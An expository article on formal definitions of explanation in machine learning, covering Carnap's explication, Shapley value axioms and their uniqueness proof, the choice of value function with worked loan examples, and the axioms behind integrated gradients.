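# Axiomatic and formal-logic definitions of explanation in machine learning

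## What a formal definition of explanation is supposed to settle

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the part of machine learning research concerned with developing methods for telling people why a model gave a particular output. Most of these methods began as algorithms that highlighted parts of an image, for example, or ranked the entries in a patient's record, and gave results that looked sensible. In a smaller body of work, researchers first define what an explanation has to be, using axioms or a formula of logic, and then ask which algorithms produce one.

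### Models, features and a loan

A trained model is a function that takes an input, made up of features such as a person's age or income, and returns a prediction. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) numbers the features from 1 to m and gives each feature i a domain Dᵢ, the set of values it can take. The feature space F = D₁ × … × Dₘ contains every combination of values, and the model computes a function π from F to a set of outputs V. The model is a classifier if V is a finite list of classes, and a regression model if V contains numbers on a scale. The function π must not be constant, because a model that always gave the same output would leave nothing to explain. An instance is an input v together with its prediction p = π(v), and an explanation problem is a model plus an instance.

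This definition does not specify where π came from. Usually a program has fitted it to examples with known outcomes, such as the records of critical-care patients and whether they survived. But a rule that somebody wrote by hand is also a model, and anyone can check claims about a small one on paper.

Suppose a lender looks at three yes-or-no features: the applicant's income is high (A), the applicant's debt is low (B), and a guarantor has promised to repay if the applicant does not (C). The lender approves the loan if (A AND B) OR C.

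| A: income high | B: debt low | C: guarantor | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | approve |
| yes | yes | no | approve |
| yes | no | yes | approve |
| yes | no | no | reject |
| no | yes | yes | approve |
| no | yes | no | reject |
| no | no | yes | approve |
| no | no | no | reject |

The applicant has all three, which puts her in the top row. Why did the lender approve her loan?

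One clerk might say she got the loan because she has a guarantor, which is enough on its own. Another might say that her high income and low debt would have got her the loan anyway. A third might say that all three features counted in her favour, the guarantor most of all, since it does alone what the other two only do together. An adviser might answer that no single feature was decisive, because she could lose any one of them and still get the loan. The first, second and fourth answers can be read off the table, and the third is a fair interpretation of it. The rule is fully visible, so the disagreement comes from different readings of the word "why" and not from the model being a black box.

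The clerks who named the guarantor, or income and debt, explained by feature selection, which means picking out a set of features and leaving out the rest. Létoffé and colleagues read such an explanation as an answer to a "Why?" question, stating that if these features have these values, the model makes the prediction being explained. The best-known exact version is the abductive explanation, a set of features that guarantees the prediction and contains no unnecessary features. The clerk who weighed all three gave something close to a feature attribution, which assigns every feature a number for its share in the prediction. The best-known exact version of feature attribution is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players.

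All four answers are local, meaning that each concerns one applicant. A global explanation describes the whole model, for example by stating that a guarantor is always enough. In the critical-care case, a global method would give age a single importance score, while a local method would give it a separate score for each patient. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) connect this difference to what the explanation is for. A scientist who asks which features govern galaxy formation wants a global explanation, while a person whose loan application failed wants the reasons for that decision.

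### The complaint that started the formal work

In the mid-2010s, many papers claimed that their models were interpretable, but few said what that meant. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) considered whether everyone agreed on a definition that nobody had written down or the term was ill-defined, and its review of the literature pointed to the latter. Some researchers meant transparency, that a person can understand how the model works. Others meant post-hoc explanation, a useful account of a prediction after the fact that may reveal little about the mechanism. Transparency itself has several meanings. If it means that a person could step through every calculation in reasonable time, then a linear model with thousands of inputs, or a very deep decision tree, may well be less transparent than a compact neural network. The common claim that linear models are interpretable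 and neural networks are not is therefore true under some definitions and false under others.

Doshi-Velez and Kim made a similar complaint about evaluation. Researchers either showed that a system was useful in some application and concluded that it must be interpretable, or they picked a class of models that they took to be interpretable and optimised within it. They wrote that both habits rest on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They thought human judgement was a reasonable first test of whether humans understand something, but this notion gives researchers no way to compare models, for example to decide whether one that uses few features is easier to interpret than one that uses few prototypes (typical examples to which it likens each new case).

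Vague definitions of explanation are a problem partly because bad explanations often don't look bad. The *Introduction* to the textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* describes a classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. Its accuracy on test images did not reveal this, which is why one would want an explanation. But if designers had tuned an explanation method until its pictures looked right, it might well have highlighted the animal instead. Lipton discussed a system in which one model plays a game and a second model, trained on what human players had said about their own moves, describes the strategy in words. Those descriptions may be fluent without matching how the first model decides. Lipton noted that people also give misleading explanations, as in college admissions, where talk of "leadership" or "originality" has hidden discrimination by race or gender.

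The complaint still stands. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds that some researchers distinguish "interpretability" from "explainability" while others use them interchangeably. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, went through 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They found that 77% proposed a new method and only 11% contained any formal definition of what the explanation was meant to achieve. User studies appeared in 11% as well. (A language model did the reading and agreed with the researchers on 88% of 25 spot checks, so the percentages are rough.)

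Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explanation can't put off definitions the way deep learning did. Deep learning has hardly suffered from developing methods before theory, because anyone could see predictive accuracy go up. Explanation has no such signal of progress, so without some definition of success, a new method is merely different from the old ones. That seems right to me as far as it goes, but it only supports having some criterion, which could also come from experiments with users.

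### Replacing a vague concept with an exact one

A formal definition is what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called an explication, which replaces an inexact concept, the explicandum, with an exact one, the explicatum. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* gives the word "planet" as an easy example. Astronomers had no binding definition and kept finding new bodies in orbit around the Sun. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union defined a planet as a body that orbits the Sun, has enough mass for its own gravity to make it nearly round, and has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. This definition excluded Pluto and kept the other eight planets. Nobody could have proved it correct, because the old concept was too vague for an exact one to match it perfectly.

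In 1950 Carnap proposed four tests for how good a replacement concept, or explicatum, is. It should be similar to the old concept, though not identical. Biologists, for example, stopped classing whales as fish, against ordinary usage, and benefited from the change. The explicatum should also be exact, with explicit rules for its use. It should be fruitful, which for Carnap meant above all that it helps to state general laws or theorems. Finally, it should be simple, but simplicity only decides between candidates that do equally well on the other tests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, notes that each test is a matter of degree.

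Axiomatic and logical definitions are exact almost by construction, and they have been fruitful in Carnap's sense because mathematicians can prove theorems about them. But Carnap had scientists in mind, and an explication of "explanation" also has to be useful to the people who receive explanations, such as loan applicants, who have no use for a theorem.

Similarity is harder to argue for, because one side of the comparison is vague. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, describe two strategies that come close to a proof. In an argument by derivation, one lists properties that any formalisation should have and shows that only one formalism has them all. The case for Shapley values takes this form, and it is only as strong as the claim that the listed properties are the right ones. In an argument from convergence, several independent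 formalisations turn out to be equivalent. This happened with computability in the 1930s, when Turing machines and two quite different formalisms defined the same functions. Feature attribution methods, by contrast, give very different answers about which features are important, so they can't all be formalising the same idea.

The word "explanation" may never have stood for a single idea. Carnap wanted people to clarify the old concept before replacing it, and one of his own cases shows why. When scientists say that evidence E "confirms" a hypothesis H, they may mean that H is likely given E, so that P(H | E) exceeds some threshold, or that E has made H more likely than it was, so that P(H | E) > P(H). Both definitions are exact, but they differ. The philosopher Carl Hempel had shown that several plausible principles about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other.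 Carnap traced this result to mixing principles that were true of one concept with principles that were true of the other. It is easy to make the same mistake with the loan example. "The guarantor was enough" and "no single feature was decisive" are both true, but nothing might satisfy a list of axioms drawn from both ways of talking.

On Carnap's view several explications of one word can live side by side for different purposes, and none of them is the correct one. This weakens a common objection to formal work, that interpretability depends so much on the user and the task that no universal mathematical definition will ever exist. Maybe none will, but a lender and a regulator could each use an exact definition without sharing it. (Not everyone is content with this: *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) proposes to derive the various properties from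 a small set of general principles, while conceding that even "simple" has no agreed formal meaning.)

The philosopher Peter Strawson raised a more troublesome objection, that to replace an everyday concept with a scientific one is "to change the subject". Carnap replied that the original problem often came from loose language and disappears once the language is precise. That may be a good answer for philosophical puzzles, but it is weaker for a loan applicant, whose practical question remains unanswered if the precise concept answers a different one.

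### Three questions to keep apart

It helps to ask separately whether a formal definition of explanation is exact, whether a given method satisfies it, and whether satisfying it helps a user.

An explanation method can use plenty of mathematics without defining exactly what it should find. LIME, a popular tool, explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the original model's behaviour near the instance. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, object that LIME's inventors never defined which features it ought to highlight. The algorithm itself serves as the definition of importance, so there is no separate standard by which its output could be wrong.

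A sound definition doesn't guarantee that a given method satisfies it. That has to be shown by proof or computation. Shapley values, for example, are exactly defined once a value is assigned to each set of features, but calculating them in full usually takes too much computation. SHAP, the standard tool, approximates them, so a theorem about the exact values does not automatically hold for SHAP's output.

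An explanation can be accurate about a model without being useful. Moshkovitz and colleagues give the example of a counterfactual explanation, an alternative input that would have received a different prediction. It can be accurate about the model but useless to a rejected applicant because it involves changing her age. In an example from Haufe and colleagues, a disease is related to blood pressure and not to age, but normal blood pressure varies with age. A good model will therefore use the patient's age to correct the reading. An attribution that gives age a score is right about the model, but a doctor who concludes that age is associated with the disease is wrong. The formal definition of a model can't distinguish between features the model uses and features associated with the disease, because it contains the function π and nothing about the data behind it. Haufe and colleagues therefore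 treat axioms as sanity checks that are worth having but are not evidence that an explanation is fit for a purpose.

Even "understanding" can be tested in more than one way. The chapter *Interpretability*, in the same textbook as the wolf example, informally defines interpretability both as the degree to which a person can understand the cause of a decision and as the degree to which a person can consistently predict the model's result. Doshi-Velez and Kim call an experiment that tests such prediction forward simulation. Someone could pass it by learning a pattern without understanding the cause. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) treats whether more correct explanations help people at all as an open empirical question.

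Some recent definitions include the user. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) defines an explanation as a representation of a model in a language L, for an audience A and a purpose P. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) requires provably correct information that measurably helps a member of a target group to understand. These definitions are closer to what people ordinarily mean by the word, but the second requires both a proof and an experiment before anything can be called an explanation. The axiomatic and logical definitions leave the audience out, so mathematicians can settle many questions about them without human participants. Choosing a definition still requires asking its users what they want, because, as Haufe and colleagues note, no formal procedure can readily check that a formalisation matches what they wanted.

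## Shapley values: the axioms and what their uniqueness proof shows

The clerk who weighed all three of the applicant's features was dividing the credit for one decision among them. In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing credit among contributors and proved that no other rule satisfies the same short list of axioms.

### Dividing what a group earns

A cooperative game consists of a set N of n players and a value function v. For any set of players S, called a coalition, v(S) is the amount its members can earn together, with v(∅) = 0. In *A value for n-person games* (1953, reissued online in 2009), Shapley asked how much taking part in such a game is worth to a player. He took three assumptions from earlier theory: players can transfer their earnings to one another, they cooperate, and v adequately describes the game. The third assumption causes most of the trouble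 in machine learning, because a trained model doesn't come with a value function.

Suppose the players join one at a time, and each receives whatever her arrival adds. This divides v(N) completely, but the shares depend on the order. The lecture notes *The Shapley value* give the example of buyers who club together for a bulk discount, where the first to join may bear large set-up costs and the later ones simply benefit. Shapley's rule removes the dependence by averaging over all n! orders. The members of S come before player i, and everyone else after her, in |S|!(n − |S| − 1)! of those orders, so her share is

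φᵢ(v) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i. With three players, joining first has weight 1/3, joining last has weight 1/3, and joining after one particular other player has weight 1/6.

### Four axioms and one rule

*An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) presents the axioms as attempts to define what makes a division fair.

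- Efficiency: the shares add up to what the full group earns, so Σφᵢ(v) = v(N). For feature attributions this axiom becomes completeness.
- Symmetry: two players who always add the same amount get the same share. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S containing neither of them, then φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v).
- Dummy: a player who never adds anything gets nothing. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, then φᵢ(v) = 0.
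- Additivity: if the same players play two games, each player's share of the combined game is the sum of her shares in the two. In symbols φ(v + w) = φ(v) + φ(w), where (v + w)(S) = v(S) + w(S).

The standard proof starts with unanimity games, where the axioms determine every player's share. For a non-empty set of players T and a number α, the unanimity game α·v_T gives a coalition α if it contains all of T and nothing otherwise. A player outside T never adds anything, so she gets 0 by the dummy axiom. The members of T are interchangeable, so they get equal shares by symmetry. The shares total α by efficiency, so each member of T gets α/|T|.

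Every other game is a weighted sum of unanimity games. There are 2ⁿ − 1 unanimity games, one for each non-empty T, and a game is specified by 2ⁿ − 1 numbers, so it is enough to show that no unanimity game is a combination of the others. Suppose a weighted sum of them, with weights that are not all zero, gave every coalition the value 0. Let T₀ be a smallest set with a non-zero weight. The sum then gives T₀ a value equal to its own weight, which isn't zero, a contradiction. The weights α_T are therefore unique, and by additivity each player's share in v is the sum of her shares in the weighted unanimity games. Since a direct check shows that Shapley's formula satisfies all four axioms, it is the only rule that does.

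The proof uses additivity only in the last step, to extend the result from the trivial games to all other games. According to the lecture notes, dropping any one of the symmetry, dummy or additivity axioms leaves several rules that satisfy the others.

### From players to features

Štrumbelj and Kononenko turned to game theory because earlier general methods of explaining a prediction could miss features that mattered. Those methods hid one feature at a time and recorded how much the prediction changed. In "1 OR 1", hiding either 1 leaves the result at 1, so both values look irrelevant. The adviser who told the loan applicant that no single feature was decisive reasoned the same way, and a method built on that reasoning would give all three of the applicant's features a score of zero.

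Štrumbelj and Kononenko looked at every set of features instead. They defined the value of a set S as the average prediction when the features in S keep the instance's values and the others vary uniformly over their possible values, minus the average prediction when all features vary. For "1 OR 1", the average when both features vary is 3/4, and fixing either one at 1 raises it to 1. The sets {1}, {2} and {1, 2} are therefore all worth 1/4. The two features together are worth 1/4 less than the sum of their separate values, and splitting this shortfall equally leaves 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8 for each. Štrumbelj and Kononenko proved that dividing every such interaction (the weight α_T in the proof above) equally among its members always gives the Shapley value. They then said what efficiency, symmetry and the dummy axiom mean for an explanation, but not what additivity means.

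Lundberg and Lee (2017) popularized the idea as SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They treated an explanation as a small linear model, g(z′) = φ₀ + Σφᵢz′ᵢ, where z′ᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent, and showed that six existing methods, including LIME, have this form. They then required three properties. Local accuracy, which is the same as completeness, requires that φ₀ and the scores add up to the prediction. Missingness requires that a feature absent from the instance scores zero. Consistency requires that a feature's score does not fall if the model changes so that the feature's contribution to every coalition grows or stays the same. According to their main theorem, only the Shapley values have all three properties.

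Lundberg and Lee's theorem is false as stated. It rests on a 1985 result by the economist Peyton Young, who also assumed symmetry, which Lundberg and Lee claimed was redundant in their setting. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) gave a counterexample in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. In it, a model multiplies three features that are almost always 0, and the instance to be explained has all three equal to 1. A method that introduces the features in one fixed order and credits each with what it adds to the output has all three properties. But it gives nearly all the credit to the last feature, while the Shapley value gives each about a third. In a bachelor's thesis, *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, van Batenburg (2025) restored the symmetry assumption and proved the corrected theorem in full. The mistake doesn't affect anyone's SHAP scores, because the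 formula already treats features symmetrically. But Lundberg and Lee's paper had over 29,000 citations by 2025, and many people who relied on its theorem can't have checked it.

### One loan, two sets of scores

None of these axioms determines v. The lender's rule has no output for an application with only the income filled in, so somebody has to decide what the rule does when a feature is "absent".

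The lender's decision is 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, and the applicant has a high income (A), low debt (B) and a guarantor (C). One option is to give features outside a coalition their values from an all-zero baseline, a reference applicant who has none of the three and whom the lender rejects. A coalition is then worth 1 if it contains C, or both A and B, and 0 otherwise.

Another option is to treat the absent features as independent tosses of a fair coin and define a coalition's value as the probability of approval. With nothing fixed, the lender approves five of the eight rows in the table of decisions, which gives 5/8. With either A or B alone fixed at "yes", it approves three of the remaining four rows, which gives 3/4. With C fixed at "yes", or A and B both fixed at "yes", approval is certain. The empty coalition must have value 0, so we subtract 5/8 from every value, which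 gives 1/8 for {A}, 1/8 for {B} and 3/8 for every other non-empty coalition.

The table shows what each feature adds in each of the six possible orders.

| Order | A, zero baseline | B, zero baseline | C, zero baseline | A, fair coins | B, fair coins | C, fair coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/8 | 0 | 1/4 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
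| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3/8 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3/8 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5/4 |
| Score (total ÷ 6) | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 5/24 |

With the zero baseline, the scores sum to 1, the difference between approval and the reference applicant's rejection. With fair coins, they sum to 3/8, the difference between certain approval and a 5/8 chance of it. Writing the zero-baseline game in terms of unanimity games, as v_{AB} + v_{C} − v_{ABC}, confirms its scores, since A gets 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 and C gets 1 − 1/3 = 2/3.

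Both sets of scores satisfy all four axioms, but the guarantor counts four times as much as high income in one set and two and a half times as much in the other. Other baselines change more than this ratio. If the reference applicant has a high income, high debt and no guarantor, the lender also rejects her. Income is then the same for both applicants and scores 0, while low debt and the guarantor tie at 1/2 each. If the reference applicant differs only in having no guarantor, the lender approves both applicants and all three scores are 0.

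Sundararajan and Najmi called the uniqueness result "meaningless" because the many versions of the Shapley value in use give such different results. That is a little strong, since the theorem does settle how to divide a total once the value function v is given. But it doesn't justify any particular v, so it can't justify any particular scores for a model.

### Choosing the value function

Three value functions are common. In the table, f is the model, x is the instance, and E is an average over the data.

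| Value function | Values of the features outside S | Worth of S, before subtracting the worth of ∅ |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | those of one reference input x′ | f(x_S, x′_rest) |
| Marginal | drawn from the data, whatever the values in S | E[f(x_S, X_rest)] |
| Conditional | drawn only from cases that match x on S | E[f(X) given X_S = x_S] |

A fixed baseline is simple to use, but someone has to choose it. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) describes a vector of zeros as standard practice for neural networks and states that researchers have studied how to compute the scores much more than how to choose the baseline. If each feature has been rescaled to have mean zero, the zeros at least represent an average input. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the freedom to choose useful. For example, a lender can give the baseline applicant the same age as a rejected applicant, so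 that the explanation attributes none of the decision to her age, which she can't change. They admit that the user then has to choose a baseline and understand how it affects the scores.

The marginal and conditional versions agree when the features are independent, as in the fair-coin calculation. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP scores with the conditional version, but because conditional averages are hard to estimate, they assumed independence and used marginal averages as an approximation. So when features are correlated, as income and debt usually are, the definition and the software use different games.

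"Marginal" can mean drawing the absent features jointly from real records or drawing each one separately. Suppose a model multiplies two features that are both 0 in half the records and both 1 in the other half, and the instance has two 1s. The model's average output is 1/2 if the features are drawn jointly and 1/4 if they are drawn separately, so the scores add up to 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 in the first case and 1 − 1/4 = 3/4 in the second. The user also has to choose which output to explain. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, compared explanations of a single model's probability, its log odds (a rescaling of the probability) and its final yes-or-no decision. The explanations disagreed about the sign of some scores and about which feature mattered most.

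### Credit for a feature the model never reads

The conditional version can give credit to a feature that has no effect on the output. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows this with a model that returns its first feature, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. Suppose x₁ records whether an applicant's income is high, which is true of half the applicants, and x₂ is another column that always happens to equal x₁. The applicant in this example has x₁ = x₂ = 1.

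When neither feature is known, the expected output is 1/2. Knowing x₁ raises it to 1. In the conditional version, knowing x₂ also raises it to 1, because x₂ reveals x₁. Each feature therefore adds 1/2 if it is added first and 0 if it is added second, so both score the average, 1/4. In the marginal version, fixing x₂ leaves x₁ to vary as before, so the expected output stays at 1/2. The unread column, x₂, scores 0, and income, x₁, scores 1/2.

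This is consistent with the dummy axiom, because the axiom applies to the players of the game v, and x₂ does add something in the conditional game. A user who hears that irrelevant features get no credit will naturally take this as a guarantee about f, but the example shows that the guarantee doesn't hold for conditional scores.

Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem with real data. They trained a linear model on the records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, yet conditional scores computed from the training data gave non-zero credit to the other seven. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made all the features' scores equal, even those of sex and body mass index. This happens because, when no other patient shares any of a patient's exact values, fixing any one feature is enough to identify her. Whichever feature is added first then receives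 all the credit, so every feature ends up with the same score.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a debate over whether features that a model never reads should get credit for indirect influence. Some people want them to. If a lender's model doesn't read race but does read a postcode that stands in for it, an auditor may want a method that gives race a score. Others, including Merrick and Taly, find it paradoxical to credit a feature when changing its value would not affect the output. Both positions seem reasonable to me, because the first is about what information the output carries and the second is about which features the model uses to compute it.

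Another problem with conditional scores is that they depend on how many columns carry the same information. Kumar and colleagues prove this in general, and a small example shows the size of the effect. Suppose a model approves when A and B are both true, A and B are again independent fair coins, and the instance to be explained has both true. The expected output is 1/4 when neither feature is known, 1/2 when one is known and 1 when both are, so A and B score 3/8 each. Now add a column C that duplicates B. A comes before both copies in a third of the orders, where it adds 1/4, and after at least one of them in the other two thirds, where it adds 1/2. Its score rises to 1/12 + 1/3 = 5/12. B and C get 1/6 each, which together is less than B had alone. The model approves the same cases as before, but A's score is now two and a half times B's instead of equal to it. If B were a protected characteristic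 and C a harmless column that matched it, two fairness audits of the same model could report different scores only because one of them left C out.

### The causal reading

Janzing and colleagues think that the marginal version is correct, not just convenient. They distinguish a person's real features from the values entered into the program. Income and the second column may always go together in the world, but the program will accept any combination, and its inputs cause its output whatever the causal relations are outside the computer. To find out what an input contributes, one should therefore set it by hand and see how the output changes. Setting an input by hand, which researchers on causality write as do(X_S = x_S), leaves the distribution of the other inputs unchanged, and averaging over that distribution gives exactly the marginal value function. Merely observing that X_S = x_S, by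 contrast, changes what one should expect of the other inputs.

On this view, Lundberg and Lee's theory was wrong but their shortcut was right, so estimating the conditional averages more accurately makes SHAP worse. Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments on linear models, taking the true attribution of feature j to be its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean. The marginal scores came much closer to this than the conditional ones. That isn't independent support for their view, because the marginal formula for a linear model reduces to exactly this expression, whether or not the features are correlated. Someone who prefers conditional scores would not accept it as the true attribution.

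One complaint applies to both versions of the Shapley value. Suppose a model adds two independent features, each of which is 1 or 2, and we explain the instance (2, 2). If the first feature is 2 with probability p and the second with probability q, their Shapley values are 1 − p and 1 − q, which differ when p and q differ. Sundararajan and Najmi call this a failure of symmetry, because the model treats the features alike and both equal 2. Janzing and colleagues reply that a rarer value is further from its feature's average and so does more to explain why the output is unusual. I find the reply convincing as long as the user knows that the comparison is with the average.

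The main objection to the marginal version is that it evaluates the model on impossible inputs. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, the third feature is always the product of the other two. Varying it alone produces inputs unlike any in the training data, where the model's outputs may be arbitrary, and these outputs enter the scores. In 2020, Slack and co-authors exploited this by building models that discriminated illegally on realistic inputs but gave different outputs on the artificial ones that SHAP's general-purpose algorithm generates, so the explanations made the models look fair. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two versions a catch-22, because the conditional version requires modelling how all the features depend on each other, while the marginal version relies on outputs that nobody has reason to trust.

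Frye and co-authors instead gave up symmetry to incorporate causal knowledge, averaging only over orders in which causes come before their effects. In the income example, if income determines the second column, income scores 1/2 and the column scores 0. If the column determines income, the column scores 1/2 and income, the only feature the model uses, scores 0. That may suit someone looking for the source of a disparity, but the scores now depend on a causal claim that can't be confirmed from the model. Kumar and colleagues regard this sensitivity to prior knowledge as a serious limitation.

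Sundararajan and Najmi instead stated the axioms for the model f, not for v. They proved that only the fixed-baseline method satisfies these versions of efficiency, symmetry, dummy and additivity along with two more conditions. The first is that changing a feature's units (from Celsius to Fahrenheit, say) must not change its score. The second is that if the model's output never falls when a feature rises, raising the feature must not lower its score. If a different condition replaces the second, the unique method is integrated gradients, which follows a smooth path from the baseline to the instance. This theorem is about f, the function to be explained, but it takes the baseline as given.

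### Can a user interpret the sum and the average?

Critics attack the additivity axiom most. Kumar and colleagues say that the sum of two games has no special meaning for feature importance, and they quote a game theory textbook that calls the axiom "mathematically convenient". The lecture notes on the Shapley value defend additivity under some interpretations of the games. If v is an expected payoff, one wants to be able to add up the payoffs from different states of the world, and if each game shares the cost of a separate service, the costs of a joint service should add up too. Without an interpretation like these, according to the notes, one can question the axiom.

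For certain models, there is a reason to require additivity. A forest of decision trees predicts the average of its trees' predictions, so Sundararajan and Najmi argue that its attributions should be the average of the trees' attributions. Kumar and colleagues themselves show that without additivity, every feature that matters in a linear model could receive the same score regardless of the size of its coefficient, which would be useless.

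They complain that Shapley scores are just as uninformative for other models. One example is a model that multiplies independent features, each with an average of zero. If any feature is left to chance, the expected output is zero, so only the full coalition can have a nonzero value and every feature gets the same score. With the values 10, 2 and 0.5, the output is 10 and each feature scores 10/3. But raising the 10 by one would add 1 to the output, while raising the 0.5 by one would add 20, so the scores don't show a user which change matters most.

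The example is a good one, but its equal scores come from using expected output as the value function v, not from additivity. In a unanimity game, where only the full coalition earns anything, symmetry and efficiency alone fix the shares. The Shapley value can also be derived without additivity. Young replaced it with the condition that a player's share depends only on what she adds to each coalition, and with efficiency and symmetry this leads to the same formula. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that even a proof that keeps additivity needs it only for games built by adding and subtracting parts of the game in question, not for arbitrary pairs. So a critic who accepts Young's conditions and still dislikes the scores has to object to the value function. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) do this in *The Explanation Game*, where they propose keeping Shapley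 values but building v from logic.

The objection to averaging is harder to answer. Kumar and colleagues point out that people usually ask why one thing happened rather than another. SHAP scores explain why the model gave this output rather than the average one, but the average may be an outcome that never occurs, such as 5/8 of an approval in the loan example. Merrick and Taly instead compare the instance with actual reference cases, which at least makes the contrast sensible. However, each score is still an average over all the coalitions a feature might join, and people care about only some comparisons. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) similarly argues that some coalitions should not count at all.

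Kumar and colleagues borrow an example about beetles that grow long wings at a certain temperature if they have either of two mutations. When asked why a beetle's wings are longer than normal, people prefer to cite the temperature, which was necessary, rather than either mutation, since neither was necessary. Kumar and colleagues think this conflicts with dividing the credit among all three. They don't compute the Shapley values, but if a beetle with both mutations is compared with one that has neither and lives at another temperature, the temperature gets 2/3 and each mutation gets 1/6. This ranking matches people's preference, even though people would leave the mutations out.

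Lundberg and Lee offered evidence that people find such divisions natural. They told 52 people a story about three men who won $5 because the best of them answered five questions correctly. The other two answered four and none. Asked how much credit each man deserved, participants gave answers that agreed much better with SHAP than with the rival methods. The Shapley value gives the men $3, $2 and $0. The result was similar in another task, where 30 people divided a sickness score between a fever and a cough. This supports the axioms as a description of fair division. But the participants already understood the rule and only had to divide the credit, whereas a loan applicant doesn't know the rule and may want to know what to do next.

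Shapley values can mislead someone who wants to know how to change a model's output. Kumar and colleagues consider a model with one feature, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x is 0 on average and the average output is 0. Someone with x = 1 has an output of 2, so her feature scores +2. She might conclude that raising x further would help, but her output is already at its maximum, so any change in x would lower it. A better baseline doesn't solve the problem when there are several features, because a feature's score is an average of several contributions, and the effect of changing that feature alone is only one of them. For example, a rejected applicant who has neither high income, low debt nor a guarantor would be approved if she found a guarantor, a change of 1. But when she is compared with the applicant who has all three, the guarantor scores only 2/3, because in a third of the orders high income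 and low debt have already secured the loan.

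## Gradient attributions: the axioms behind integrated gradients

The partial derivative ∂F/∂xᵢ measures how a model's output F responds to a small change in feature i when the other features stay fixed, and the gradient is the list of these derivatives. In a linear model the derivatives are the coefficients, and practitioners often multiply each coefficient by the feature's value to see what the feature adds to the prediction. Multiplying gradients by feature values looks like a natural way to do the same for a neural network.

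Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use a network with one feature to show why this fails. The network computes f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. If the baseline is 0 and the instance is 2, the output has risen by 1 and only x has changed, but x scores zero because the slope at 2 is zero.

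Sundararajan and colleagues used axioms to look for a better attribution method because they could not find an experiment that would distinguish a bad method from a bad model. One common test blanks out the highest-scoring pixels of an image and measures how far the prediction falls. But the prediction may fall because the blanked image is unlike anything the network saw in training.

### The axioms

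Write x for the instance and x′ for the baseline.

- Sensitivity (a): if x and x′ differ in only one feature and get different outputs, that feature has a non-zero score.
- Sensitivity (b): the dummy axiom applied to the model, so a feature that never affects the output scores zero.
- Implementation invariance: two models that compute the same function get the same attributions.
- Completeness: as before, the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′).
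- Linearity: additivity with weights, so the scores for the model aF + bG are a times those for F plus b times those for G.
- Symmetry preservation: suppose that swapping two features never changes the output. If the two have equal values in the instance and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores.

Implementation invariance is the one without a counterpart among Shapley's axioms, since a game has no wiring. Two popular methods violate it. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) avoid the flat-slope problem by working with whole changes in value instead of slopes, and they pass the credit for the output back through the network one layer at a time. Sundararajan and colleagues tested them on these two networks:

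f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The quantities inside the outer ReLU differ only when x₁ is below 1, and then both networks output 0, so f and g are the same function. For both, the output rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the instance (3, 1). In f, the quantity inside the outer ReLU goes from −1 to 1, with x₁ contributing 3 and x₂ contributing −1. Only half of that change reaches the output, so DeepLIFT halves both contributions and gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5. In g, the threshold is subtracted from x₁ inside the inner ReLU, so the contributions are 2 and −1. The whole change reaches the output, so DeepLIFT keeps these as the scores. The threshold therefore reduces the size of both scores in f, but only the score of x₁ in g. LRP's scores for the two networks also differ.

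Sundararajan and colleagues attribute the problem to the chain rule, which holds for derivatives but, they write, not for finite changes. It does hold for finite changes through a single chain of functions, because the intermediate changes cancel. The problem arises when a change in a layer's output has to be divided among several inputs, as here.

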